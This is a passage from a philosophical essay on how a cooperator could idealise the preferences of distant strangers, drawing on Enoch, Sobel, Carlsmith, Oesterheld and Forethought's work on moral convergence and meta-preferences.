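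Enoch also argues that giving the right answers is not enough to justify idealising desires, because many possible theories could be adjusted to give the same answers. Another justification, from Lewis, is that people already try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that ordinary people are realists about value, so they think they are finding out about something independent of their desires. He allows, however, that a subjectivist could admit that ordinary thought about value is partly confused and offer a revised notion that keeps as much of it as possible. Sobel observes that many of the best-known defenders of informed desires were already doing this, which makes Enoch's conclusion less damaging than it first appears.

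Sobel also argues that informed desires have authority because they respond to what the options would really be like, a justification he thinks Enoch missed. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester could take these precautions without favouring any flavour in advance. Her taste still determines which flavour is her favourite, and the precautions only ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the theory would be unlikely to choose a fully informed self as the judge, since critics often complain that nobody could know what such a being would want.

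Sobel's reason seems sound for the poisoned glass, since the woman wants something the glass doesn't contain. It justifies giving a person accurate information and experience, but it doesn't show that they should also be more consistent, more dispassionate or more empathetic, or that their views after hearing a clever argument have more authority than their views before. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a list of eight mistakes that idealisation might correct. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a simple robot without feelings. Alfred is mistaken about what his actions achieve, and information would correct him. Most of the others are different. Betty is devoted to a cause, but would reject her feelings if she knew that they came from wanting to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. We can call these errors only if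 we give some of a person's attitudes authority over others.

Sobel did not persuade Enoch. In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch starts by observing that philosophers who base values on people's responses rarely let all actual responses count. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. He argues that subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

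Giving up idealisation altogether would have serious drawbacks. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers the view that "X is wrong" is true for a person whenever she disapproves of X. Her moral attitudes would then always be correct for her, so she could never make moral progress and would have no reason to reflect. Enoch could reply that a theory's drawbacks don't explain why the alternative is true. But a cooperator doesn't need a theory of what makes things good. Steve can refuse to hand over the glass because the woman would thank him for refusing, whether or not her informed desires constitute her good.

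### No neutral procedure

A helper who has some reason to idealise an agent's preferences still needs an idealisation procedure, a specified way of getting from the preferences the agent has to the ones that count. Carlsmith contrasts humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a dedicated slot. One could make Clippy vastly more intelligent and check that its goal stayed the same, but one would hardly need to idealise it, because anyone could read its values from the slot. Humans instead have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs. On the view that Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, a person's values just are what the procedure produces from this tangle, so nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserves those values.

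He considers whether the facts alone could determine the right procedure. Full information is the best candidate, because a person who has it has nothing left to learn about the world, so any remaining choices are up to her. But information doesn't settle conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. If knowing some of the facts doesn't settle how she should weigh adventure against security, knowing all of them may not either. Some philosophers appeal to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles fit her judgements about particular cases. She still has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Scientists prefer simple theories, perhaps because the truth is often simple, but a subjectivist doesn't believe in an independent truth about value that simplicity could help her find.

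A person's own views about how to reflect might settle the matter instead. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on them when it refers to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith sees three problems with this. First, people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and they can't resolve the conflict by reflecting in the best way, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the disagreement by voting under the best rule. Second, it is unclear why preferences about preferences should override other preferences. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants not to want it, but both of these are only desires. Third, a person might be wrong about how to reflect. She could favour a method that made her opinions permanent before she had learned much, and if her own approval determined which method was right, her choice couldn't be a mistake.

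It is circular to reply that she wouldn't favour that method if she were better informed, because this uses an idealised self to decide how to idealise her. It is also too easy a test to ask whether the person a procedure produces would approve of that procedure. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well believe that the brainwashing had shown her what matters. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because there could always be more. Ten copies of a person might reason for a thousand years while ten others checked every step, but there could instead be a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number.

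Carlsmith calls his further objection passivity. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information and asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do now, but she is waiting for that answer before she acts. Somebody has to make a choice that doesn't copy another self's choice. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that idealised selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. A friend of his was distressed by the idea that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend is free to reject that self.

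This may be good advice for someone deciding what to care about, but a helper can't use it in the same way. If the stranger's values depend partly on choices she hasn't made, there is no complete set of idealised preferences for anyone else to discover, even with a perfect understanding of her mind.

A more practical method is to idealise in small steps rather than jump straight to a self with a galaxy-sized brain. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested starting with obvious improvements, such as giving people time to think without the threat of disaster, and letting the slightly improved selves choose the next step. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable and would defer to such selves over his present one. But the reader admitted that even the simple steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and that she would face the hard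 questions again after dealing with the obvious problems.

### Persuasion and the order of arguments

Some processes change a person's mind without improving her judgement. Oesterheld imagines a moral or religious scripture that hypnotises and brainwashes whoever reads it. People would not want distant cooperators to "idealise" their values that way. He also suspects that some ordinary moral arguments are tricks that lead people to positions they would rather not hold.

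One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked with any content. If an orator could have convinced his audience of anything, his convincing them of a particular view doesn't count in its favour. Carlsmith finds the test both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because people grow attached to their home town and would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there, yet few would call that brainwashing. It is too lenient because some dubious influences do depend on their content. He imagines a novel, free of false statements and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She thinks this would corrupt her, although after reading it she would say it had shown her a better way to live. A rule that she must have full information would require her to read the book, but this doesn't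 show that her later opinion is right.

Even if each argument is respectable, she has to hear them in some order, and that order can affect what she concludes. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment on several hundred professional philosophers, with comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. Participants judged pairs of hypothetical cases, shown in different orders to different people. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man into its path. Other cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether an unlucky outcome makes an act morally worse.

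The order affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups. It also changed how many philosophers afterwards endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm intended as a means differently from harm that is merely foreseen. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used trolley cases and a choice between two responses to a disease, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as lives lost. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among participants who reported expertise or a stable prior opinion on those issues.

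These experiments measured survey answers, and the small amount of extra reflection they involved is far from the conditions that theorists of idealisation have in mind. They don't show that anyone's values would end up permanently different. The result about principles is the most relevant, because a person who has accepted a principle may use it to judge the next case. Oesterheld worries about this effect, because someone who hears moral arguments in one order may lock into a position and resist all later arguments. If their views could lock into more than one position, there may be no unique answer to what they would want after hearing every argument.

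Another of Carlsmith's cases shows how this could happen. Giovanni is drawn to three claims:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. To extend Carlsmith's example, suppose Giovanni considers the claims one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts what he has already accepted. He will always reject the last one, so the six possible orders lead to three end points, with two orders leading to each. Depending on which claim comes last, he concludes that he must donate the money, that distance matters morally, or that he may let the child in the pond drown. In every case, he has considered the same claims and reasoned without contradiction.

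Giovanni could avoid this by waiting until he had seen all three claims and then giving up the one he found least convincing. Carlsmith supposes that he would give up the third. So order need not matter to a reasoner who can keep everything in mind and whose convictions have fixed strengths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that human convictions are less fixed, since order influenced how people judged the cases themselves. The ice cream test deals with order by varying it and seeing which flavour wins overall. This works if the person has a steady preference that order only disturbs. If the order of arguments helps to form the preference, an average over orders combines the preferences of many possible versions of the person and may not match what any of them wants.

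### Counting only what the procedures agree on

If different idealisation procedures lead to different results, a helper could use only what the results share. Carlsmith hopes for something like this. His possible idealised selves might disagree about much, but he doubts that many would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing as much helium as possible. Many useful concepts are vague, such as baldness, which clearly applies to some people even though others are borderline cases.

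Each acceptable idealisation procedure produces a ranking of outcomes for a given person. She determinately prefers x to y if every one of these rankings places x above y. If she determinately prefers x to y and y to z, she also determinately prefers x to z, so her determinate preferences can't be circular. But many pairs of outcomes will have no agreed ranking.

This keeps the simple corrections. Under any reasonable procedure, the woman would learn about the poison and Lonnie would look for clear fluids. This also keeps many of people's strong aversions, if Carlsmith is right about his possible selves. It leaves out questions that reflection could settle either way. At all of Giovanni's end points, it is permissible for him to save the drowning child, but the end points differ on whether he must and on what he owes to children far away.

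How much the requirement that procedures agree leaves out depends on which procedures are acceptable, because adding a procedure can remove agreement but never create it. Suppose, unrealistically, that each procedure independently has a 95 per cent chance of producing a given preference. Twenty procedures would all produce it about 36 per cent of the time, and a hundred would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Real procedures should agree far more often, because they start from the same person. But a single procedure that produced a preference for eating bricks would still remove the agreement against it. Someone therefore has to exclude brainwashing, hypnotic scriptures and perhaps the egoist novel, so the problem of choosing a procedure returns in a milder form. As Carlsmith notes, people who can't agree on the best voting rule may still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

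Requiring only a majority of procedures to agree would prevent a single procedure from blocking a preference that the others share, but it can give the person circular preferences, which is one of the faults that idealisation is supposed to remove. Suppose one procedure ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

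Averaging the results has a different defect, which is that the ranking depends on how each self's utilities are scaled. Suppose a person has two equally good idealised selves, and a helper could do her one of two favours. The agreed favour is worth 3 to each self, and the divisive favour is worth 10 to the first self and −2 to the second. The divisive favour has the higher average, 4 compared with 3. But utility functions have no natural unit, so multiplying all the second self's numbers by four doesn't change her preferences. The agreed favour is then worth 3 and 12, an average of 7.5, and the divisive one is worth 10 and −8, an average of 1. Averaging therefore requires a decision about how to compare the selves, much like deciding how to weight different cooperators in the compromise utility function. Unanimity doesn't require this decision, because on either scale both selves prefer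 the agreed favour to nothing and disagree about the divisive one.

Requiring unanimity also has a drawback for someone who already has firm convictions. If she cares deeply about a goal that one acceptable procedure would abandon, a helper who counts only unanimous preferences will ignore that goal, even though she would fight for it today. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay raised this objection to the argument that deferring to reflection can only help, which holds that she learns something important if all the procedures converge and loses nothing if they don't. Carlsmith agreed that confidence in one's present values may justify more conservative kinds of idealisation, which would protect the goal by shrinking the set of acceptable procedures.

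If we require unanimity among the acceptable idealisation procedures, each agent has a set of utility functions, one for each procedure, instead of a single one. A helper then cannot always say which act is best for a stranger, but she can check whether an act is better than doing nothing according to every function in the set. The acts most likely to pass this test, such as small favours and preventing things the stranger would hate, are also those that require only a rough model of the stranger's values.

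## Idealising the values of strangers

A helper who can't observe distant agents might still be able to learn their values if all agents who reflected long enough came to want the same things. She would only have to work out what she herself would want after learning every relevant fact and thinking it through. The answer would also hold for the distant agents, whatever their bodies or history.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

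In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it, in her actual circumstances, were she fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent. Such a person is close to Railton's adviser. But Smith held that people who argue about what there is reason to do are disagreeing about a single question, which makes sense only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He was encouraged by how often moral arguments bring people to agree, but accepted that without such convergence there would be no reasons of the kind he describes.

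Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, suggests another way to know the values of distant civilisations. If it is true, and any rational agent who investigates the moral facts comes to care about them, two civilisations could reach the same ethics without contact, just as Hofstadter's two schoolchildren reach the same answer.

Not every realist has to expect this. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses the thesis that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, which would persist even among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. A realist who accepts this thesis must expect rational, informed agents to agree, but one who rejects it can hold that some rational minds will never find the moral facts. A helper who had found them would then still not know what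 strangers want.

Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, examines a different sort of convergence. Derek Parfit defended realism against the argument from disagreement by trying to show that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics agree. Even if he succeeded, agreement about which acts are wrong would be of limited use to a cooperator, who needs to know how strangers rank outcomes in places where they will never act. Two people can agree that breaking promises is wrong without agreeing on whether a distant galaxy should contain art or happy animals.

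Sharon Street argued in 2009 that perfectly coherent agents, whom she called "ideally coherent eccentrics", could have values most people find bizarre. One is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and has no false beliefs or conflicting desires that reflection could correct. Another, borrowed from Parfit, cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Street accepted that such a Caligula would have good reason to torture people. Smith could reply that an agent like this isn't fully rational, because rationality involves more than Street allows.

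A helper doesn't need to decide who counts as rational. If Caligula thinks about Newcomb's problem as she does and his decisions correlate with hers, he is a potential cooperator either way. But agents like him may be rare, and a few of them in a very large multiverse would hardly affect the compromise utility function. The helper therefore needs to know how far the values of the agents who actually exist would diverge.

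### How far reflection might spread people out

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most of humanity's descendants who hold power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good, and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, and most of their reasons apply equally to strangers.

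People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both support curing diseases. But if technology let them design whole lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider nearly worthless. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put the church under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

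History doesn't clearly show that people are discovering moral truths, either. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the worldwide shift towards broadly liberal values is best explained by people discovering moral truths through intuition. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that antirealism, which denies that moral truths exist independently of minds, fits the record better. Forethought mentions other explanations: a single wave of change that could easily have gone another way, the demands of industrial economies, and the pressure to conform that comes with trade and the risk of war. People with modern values will also naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with Hofstadter's story of a man who watches the sun set over the sea and marvels that the line of light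 on the waves points straight at him.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. A note models this by treating each person's views as a random walk. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting 10,000 times as long puts them 100 times as far apart.

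The model makes the large assumption that nothing draws the walkers back together. After 10,000 random steps of one unit each, a walker is typically about 100 units from where she started. If she also moved 1 per cent of the way towards a fixed point before each step, she would typically stay about 7 units from that point, however long she walked. A weak pull is enough to produce convergence, so the disagreement is about whether such a pull exists.

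If moral realism is true, people's beliefs may be drawn towards the moral truth, but Forethought doubts that their motives would reliably follow. It expects the correct ethics to seem alien to most people. On one theory, believing that an act is wrong necessarily makes a person more averse to it, so people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their interests. On the opposing theory, a person can sincerely believe she ought to give more to charity without becoming any more inclined to do so, and whole civilisations could therefore agree about morality and still want different things.

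If moral realism is false, a helper can't count on objective moral facts to make people's values converge. Their values might still converge if there were one correct way to idealise everyone's preferences, but Forethought points out that such a procedure would have the same kind of objective authority that leads people to reject realism. If each person instead follows the procedure she prefers, the procedures will differ, for example in how far they let someone move from her starting point. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, aiming for as much happiness as possible, might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain should have them.

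Forethought considers three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a reasonably high proportion of all three converge. It thinks the second, though commonly believed, is less plausible than it looks. Human nature seems too vague to lead all humans to the same precise view of the best future. If something about the world did lead them there, such as the strength of certain arguments, it should lead aliens there too. On this reasoning, either a helper can infer a lot about everyone's idealised values from her own, or she can't infer even her neighbours'.

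That contrast is too sharp for a cooperator's purposes, because Forethought sets a very demanding standard. People meet it only if they would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. Two people could fall short of this and still agree that torture is terrible. A helper who mainly wants to prevent things strangers hate could therefore learn something about their values from her own reflection, even if views about the ideal future never converged.

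Readers have offered several reasons for more optimism. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the essay, and one reader replied that a minority who seek moral truth could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse answered that the most persuasive views may not be the right ones. This wouldn't matter to a helper, who needs to know what strangers want, whether or not they are right to want it. If a false idea persuaded every kind of mind, she could still use it to predict what they want. But a minority on one planet can't influence another, so the same ideas would have to arise and win separately on each.

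Other commenters expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, especially people like themselves. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, this may be like a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever, since both may become very different people. Even if the commenters are right, their wish does little to help someone identify values, because if every agent wanted only that the others get what they want, there would be nothing for anyone to provide.

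In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse granted that someone could coherently trust the processes shaping the future to approximate her own idealised reflection closely enough. He thought such views were harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless. Another participant questioned whether it makes sense to aim at a narrow target that people will probably miss, and preferred to look for improvements that are large, fairly easy to reach and likely to last. Someone helping strangers whose values they know only roughly has even more reason to look for such improvements.

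### Twenty sadists

ECL raises a more specific worry about convergence. Cooperators are not a random sample of agents, because they all accept some decision theory that supports superrational cooperation. If the reasoning that leads to the right decision theory also leads to the right morality, cooperators might all share the same values, even if other agents don't.

Oesterheld's main answer is that a decision theory doesn't tell anyone which goals to have. He illustrates this with a game for 20 sadists. If we keep the numbers from the original donation game, each sadist who cooperates gives every other player two hours with a victim, and each who defects gets five hours for herself. The victims are tortured for 100 hours in total if all the sadists defect, and for 760 if they all cooperate.

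Superrationality recommends that the sadists cooperate, but morally they should defect, since this would spare their victims 660 hours. A sadist who understands superrationality perfectly will therefore do more harm than one who doesn't, and the theory gives her no reason to stop.

One could define a "moral decision theory" by combining the correct theory of choice with the correct morality, and some people might consider it the objectively right decision theory. Oesterheld replies that a sadist would have no reason to adopt it, because ordinary, instrumental decision theory would still be available and would better help her get what she wants. He also notes that cooperators needn't have found the one correct decision theory, since several support superrationality.

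The sadists' game shows that accepting superrationality doesn't commit an agent to any particular goals. It doesn't refute Smith, whose fully rational person does much more than choose good means to her ends. It also doesn't show that goals and decision theories are unrelated in practice. The habits that lead someone to think for years about Newcomb's problem may also make her unusually willing to revise her moral views. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision methods may be correlated across the multiverse, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make superrationality much less important. He is making a judgement about minds nobody has observed. His example of two people with similar decision theories and different values, Yudkowsky and Tomasik, supports that judgement only slightly, since neither has finished reflecting.

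### What agreement would do to trade

If cooperators converged completely, the shortcut would work but would have little use. An agent who knows that everyone shares her values can just pursue her own, and the others will do the same. Oesterheld makes an exception for values that require coordination across regions. For instance, if everyone wants each theorem proved once, somewhere, they still gain by not all working on the same one.

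If agents diverge, they have more to offer each other and less idea of what to offer. A small invented model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a helper shares a proportion s of a stranger's values. Both of them serve the shared part anyway, so they can only trade over the remaining 1 − s. Suppose also that the helper guesses at this remainder by imagining herself in the stranger's place, and that her chance of guessing correctly is s. If a favour costs the helper 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient when the guess is right, and both always make the same decision about whether to help, each gains on average

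(1 − s)(5s − 1)

The gain is greatest when s is 0.6, and zero when s is 1 because there is nothing to trade. When s is below 0.2, they lose by trying to trade, because too many favours go wrong.

A helper can understand people who don't resemble her, and the assumption that she can't is the weakest one here. Someone who hates chess, for example, can know exactly what a chess player would like for her birthday. Cooperation between distant agents would work best if their values differed in ways an outsider could predict. Evidence about how values arise is therefore more useful to a cooperator than a proof that all values end up the same.

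The donation game also shows that agents can know one another's wishes perfectly and still have something to trade. Each player wants money in her own account, so they want the same kind of thing but different outcomes. Full agreement removes the gains from trade only if everybody wants the same state of the world. But self-centred wants like these are hard to satisfy through ECL, because a helper in another universe can't pay into anyone's account.

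Differences don't guarantee gains either. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob's views look similar, but no act of worship satisfies both of them. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia. Trade is most useful when the same resources can satisfy two sets of values at once, as when people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom create a society that is both happy and wise. Annie would probably find Bob easier to understand than Claudia, even though she probably has less to gain from trading with him.

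### Letting strangers decide how others idealise them

If reflection leads different agents to different values, a helper has to choose an idealisation procedure for each of them. Oesterheld proposes that the helper follow the stranger's own meta-preferences, which include preferences about how others should idealise the stranger's values. His brief argument seems to rest on three premises.

1. Agents have preferences about how others idealise their values. Almost nobody, for instance, would want a helper to serve the values she would have after reading a hypnotic scripture.
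2. An agent does better, by her own standards, if distant cooperators idealise her values in the way she wants.
3. All cooperators face the same choice about whose meta-preferences to follow, so what one of them decides is evidence of what the others decide.

It follows that a helper who respects strangers' wishes about idealisation can expect more strangers to respect hers. Suppose there are four equally common procedures, and a favour is worth 1 to its recipient if the helper uses the recipient's procedure and 0.2 if she uses a different one. If all helpers impose their own procedures, a favour is worth 0.4 on average. If they all use the recipient's, it is worth 1. Assuming, as before, that others match her choice 80 per cent of the time, a helper should expect favours worth 0.88 on average if she uses the recipient's procedure and 0.52 if she imposes her own. Using the recipient's is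 better unless imposing her own is worth more than 0.36 to her.

These numbers are made up, and the third premise is the most open to doubt. Agents who favour the same procedure as a helper would treat her as she wishes whichever policy they adopted, so she gains only if her choice is evidence of how agents who favour other procedures will choose. If her following raises the chance that they follow by 10 percentage points instead of 60, the advantage falls from 0.36 to 0.06.

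Carlsmith objects to giving a person's wishes about her own desires special authority over her other wishes. His objection doesn't apply here, because Oesterheld's argument gives them no such authority. If Harriet wants to be rid of her wish to see a colleague suffer, a helper needn't decide which of the two wishes is the real Harriet's. The helper only needs to know how Harriet would want others to treat the conflict, because that is what Harriet would want them to find out about her.

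The rule still leads to a regress. Imagine a believer who wants helpers to idealise her values only through further study of her scripture, because she thinks a prophet wrote it, when in fact a forger did. If the helpers follow her wish, they rely on the same kind of mistake that made the thirsty woman ask for poisoned water. If they correct the mistake first, they have idealised a meta-preference, and they need a procedure for doing that. The believer may have views about this procedure too, and those may also rest on mistakes.

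A helper also cannot always keep idealising someone's values until they stop changing. A hermit might believe that people think best alone, but conclude after years of solitude that she needs critics. After years of debate, she might decide that company has made her a conformist and return to solitude. Each procedure leads her to endorse the other, so she has no stable final preference between them.

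Cooperators could stop the regress by returning to the question that justified the rule and asking how they would want helpers to respond if they themselves had mistaken ideas about reflection. Most people would presumably want helpers to take the forgery into account, but far fewer would want a stranger to apply a hundred rounds of correction, each authorised only by the one before. This suggests that helpers should correct plain factual errors in a person's meta-preferences and then stop, though exactly where to stop is a matter of judgement.

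A stranger's meta-preferences may also conflict. She may want her views to be consistent and also want nobody to argue her out of her loyalty to her family. Oesterheld refers to Stuart Armstrong's post *Divergent preferences and meta-preferences*, which discusses cases where an AI's choice between two actions influences what a person later chooses. If the person would be content either way, her contentment afterwards doesn't show which action the AI should have taken. A distant cooperator can't influence the stranger, but has the same difficulty when imagining how the stranger would develop, because the result may depend on whether the cooperator imagines her meeting a philosopher or a priest first.

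Conflicts between agents are easier to resolve. A missionary may want helpers to idealise everyone's values, not just his own, by having each person read his holy book. A helper who did this to other people would violate their meta-preferences. The rule must therefore let each agent decide only how her own values are idealised. The missionary's wish about other people's values is an ordinary preference about the world, and has no more weight than anyone else's.

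Oesterheld concedes that his rule solves the problem only in theory, because finding out which procedures other superrational agents would approve of seems very difficult. It may well be harder than finding out what they value, because people act on their values every day but most never have to say how a stranger should correct their opinions. Forethought suspects that most people would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good as confusing, expect their views to survive it, or see their idealised self as an unwelcome alien. In its example, someone choosing a birthday present for her partner might be persuaded by countless years of ethical reflection that she can't justify favouring her partner over anyone else, but it is far from clear that she would want to act on that today.

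As Forethought also suggests, some people might accept reflection only within limits, for instance only if it could never lead them away from their religion or from environmentalism. A helper who follows the rule would have to respect such limits, even when she thinks they keep people from correcting a mistake. In practice, she may know little more than that nearly everyone would refuse deception, hypnosis and any procedure designed to give them her own opinions.

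### Idealising others into agreement

That last kind of procedure is tempting because a helper can use it without noticing. Oesterheld uses his own views as an example. He cares a great deal about the suffering of wild animals, whereas deep ecologists value nature for its own sake and want people to leave it alone. He might suppose they would change their minds if they properly understood Darwinian evolution and how much wild animals suffer. He might even conclude that their idealised values support intervening in nature or destroying habitats, and believe he was doing them a favour by acting on those values.

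He does think that many people's views of nature would change significantly if they understood these subjects. But he notes some evidence against this: many biologists, who presumably understand evolution, care about conservation, and two popular biology textbooks he checked appear to endorse it. The evidence isn't decisive, since people who already love nature may be more likely to study biology, and as far as he could tell neither textbook covers wild animal suffering.

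An environmentalist could idealise Oesterheld's values in the same way. She might suppose he has never spent enough time contemplating the natural world, and that if he had, he would find it magnificent despite its cruelty. She would then leave nature untouched, or spread it to other planets, and believe she was doing this for him. He admits that enough time among beautiful landscapes might change his mind, but he wouldn't accept this as a fair way to idealise his values, because he thinks it would only reinforce one side's case without offering new arguments or a balanced view.

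Suppose the two of them live in different universes and both reason like this. He reduces wild nature in his universe and she expands it in hers. Each does what they would have done without cooperating, yet believes they have done the other a favour. Oesterheld calls this "superrationalizing", or using superrationality to justify what one already wanted to do. Because cooperators' decisions are correlated, a helper who does this has evidence that others are doing the same to her.

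Even an honest helper who imagines a stranger hearing "the arguments" is likely to imagine mostly arguments for the helper's own position. People know the arguments for their own position best, and tend to find them more convincing than the arguments they know for other positions. If they had known equally good arguments for another view, they might well have adopted it.

Oesterheld's clearest example is a mother who believes that everybody's idealised values would put her son ahead of all other children, because anyone who spent as much time with him as she has would love him as she does. She may be right that they would love him, but every other mother could say the same about her own child, and most people's meta-preferences would reject a procedure that introduces them to one child and not the rest.

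These cases suggest a test for a helper to apply before idealising a stranger's values. She can describe the procedure in general terms and ask whether she would accept it if someone who disagreed with her applied it to her. The test follows from the third premise, since her use of a procedure is evidence that people with other views are using the same kind of procedure on her. The description has to be general because the mother would gladly let anyone idealise her values by having her spend more time with her own son. She must also be willing to spend years with somebody else's child if that child's mother chose the procedure.

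Steve's decision about the poisoned water easily passes the test. Hardly anyone would mind if someone who disagreed with them about everything else took account of poison in their glass. Showing deep ecologists how wild animals suffer might pass too, but only as part of a procedure that also shows people like Oesterheld whatever they have missed about nature. Sobel's defence of informed desires relied on accurate experience as well as facts, so it would be arbitrary to count footage of a dying gazelle as information but not a month in a forest.

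A procedure can pass this test and still be wrong for the stranger, because the helper is consulting her own meta-preferences. A philosopher who is happy to be argued out of any belief would approve of a relentless debate that a devout person would consider an assault. The test can also fail if the helper is so certain that every fair procedure leads to her own view that she accepts almost any procedure without seriously imagining that it might change her mind. The test works best for ruling procedures out, and a helper who knows anything about the stranger's attitude to reflection should use that as well.

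### Endorsing reflection in order to win

Oesterheld considers whether cooperators should encourage people in their own part of the multiverse to reflect more on morality. He thinks far more agents probably want the world to follow carefully considered values than want the opposite. His main evidence is that humans think about morality and engage with one another's moral views. He would benefit too, because he is unsure which experiences of insects and other small minds count as morally relevant suffering, and how ethics should deal with infinities.

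Encouraging debate might not lead people closer to what distant cooperators want. Oesterheld mentions research on attitude polarisation, including a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder, and both groups reported holding their original opinions more strongly afterwards.

Oesterheld suggests that most people favour moral debate partly because they expect their own side to win. If they didn't think they had the better arguments, they might not hold their positions. But people with incompatible views can't all be right about this. Someone who wants reflection only because she expects it to vindicate her may therefore be mistaken, and if she learned that she was, she might no longer want it.

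Suppose there are five rival moral camps, and each is 80 per cent confident that everyone would adopt its view after enough reflection. Their confidence adds up to 400 per cent, although at most one can be right. A member of one camp values a future shaped by her own view at 1, a future shaped by any rival view at 0.1, and a compromise without further reflection at 0.4. At 80 per cent confidence, she expects a value of 0.82 from reflection, so she supports it. If she learns that her camp's chance is only 20 per cent, she expects 0.28 and prefers the compromise.

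This makes Oesterheld's rule unstable for people like her. She asks others to idealise her values, and the first correction they make removes her reason for asking. Her request is consistent, just as a patient can agree to a test and learn from it that she shouldn't have the operation. A helper could still correct her mistakes about poison or forged scriptures, but would have no mandate to replace her moral outlook with whatever a long debate produced.

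People who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, would keep their wish for reflection. Forethought contrasts two versions of a woman called Alice. The first wants to help the poor and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. The second wants to do what is best and currently believes that this means helping the poor, so she doesn't lose if debate changes her mind. Oesterheld is in a similar position with his questions about insects and infinities, because he has no settled answer to defend. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people who haven't yet reflected don't know where reflection would lead them, and may be more willing to commit to a widely endorsed process now than after seeing the result. A helper therefore has better grounds for idealising the values of strangers who are undecided than those of strangers who welcome debate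 because they are sure of winning it.

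## Which kinds of preferences count

A stranger's values still include different kinds of preferences after a helper has idealised them. She may want wars to end, a rival to suffer, her children to do well and the galaxy to be full of music. Oesterheld holds that helpers should serve whichever preferences guide what an agent does, whatever their kind, and ignore any others. Helpers might instead select preferences by whether they are moral, whether they come from instinct or reasoning, or whether the agent's choices reveal them.

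### Moral wants and other wants

Oesterheld counts his preference for peace over war as moral and his preference for bananas over carrots as non-moral. Similarly, he thinks his wish for beings elsewhere in the multiverse to be happy is moral, but his wish for their civilisations to be fascinating or beautiful, like those in science fiction, is not.

He suggests that moral preferences may be the ones we want other people to share, or the ones that are somehow universal. These criteria can conflict in one of his borderline cases, a cancer patient who wants charitable work to focus on cancer. She wants everyone to share this preference, but she has it because of her own illness.

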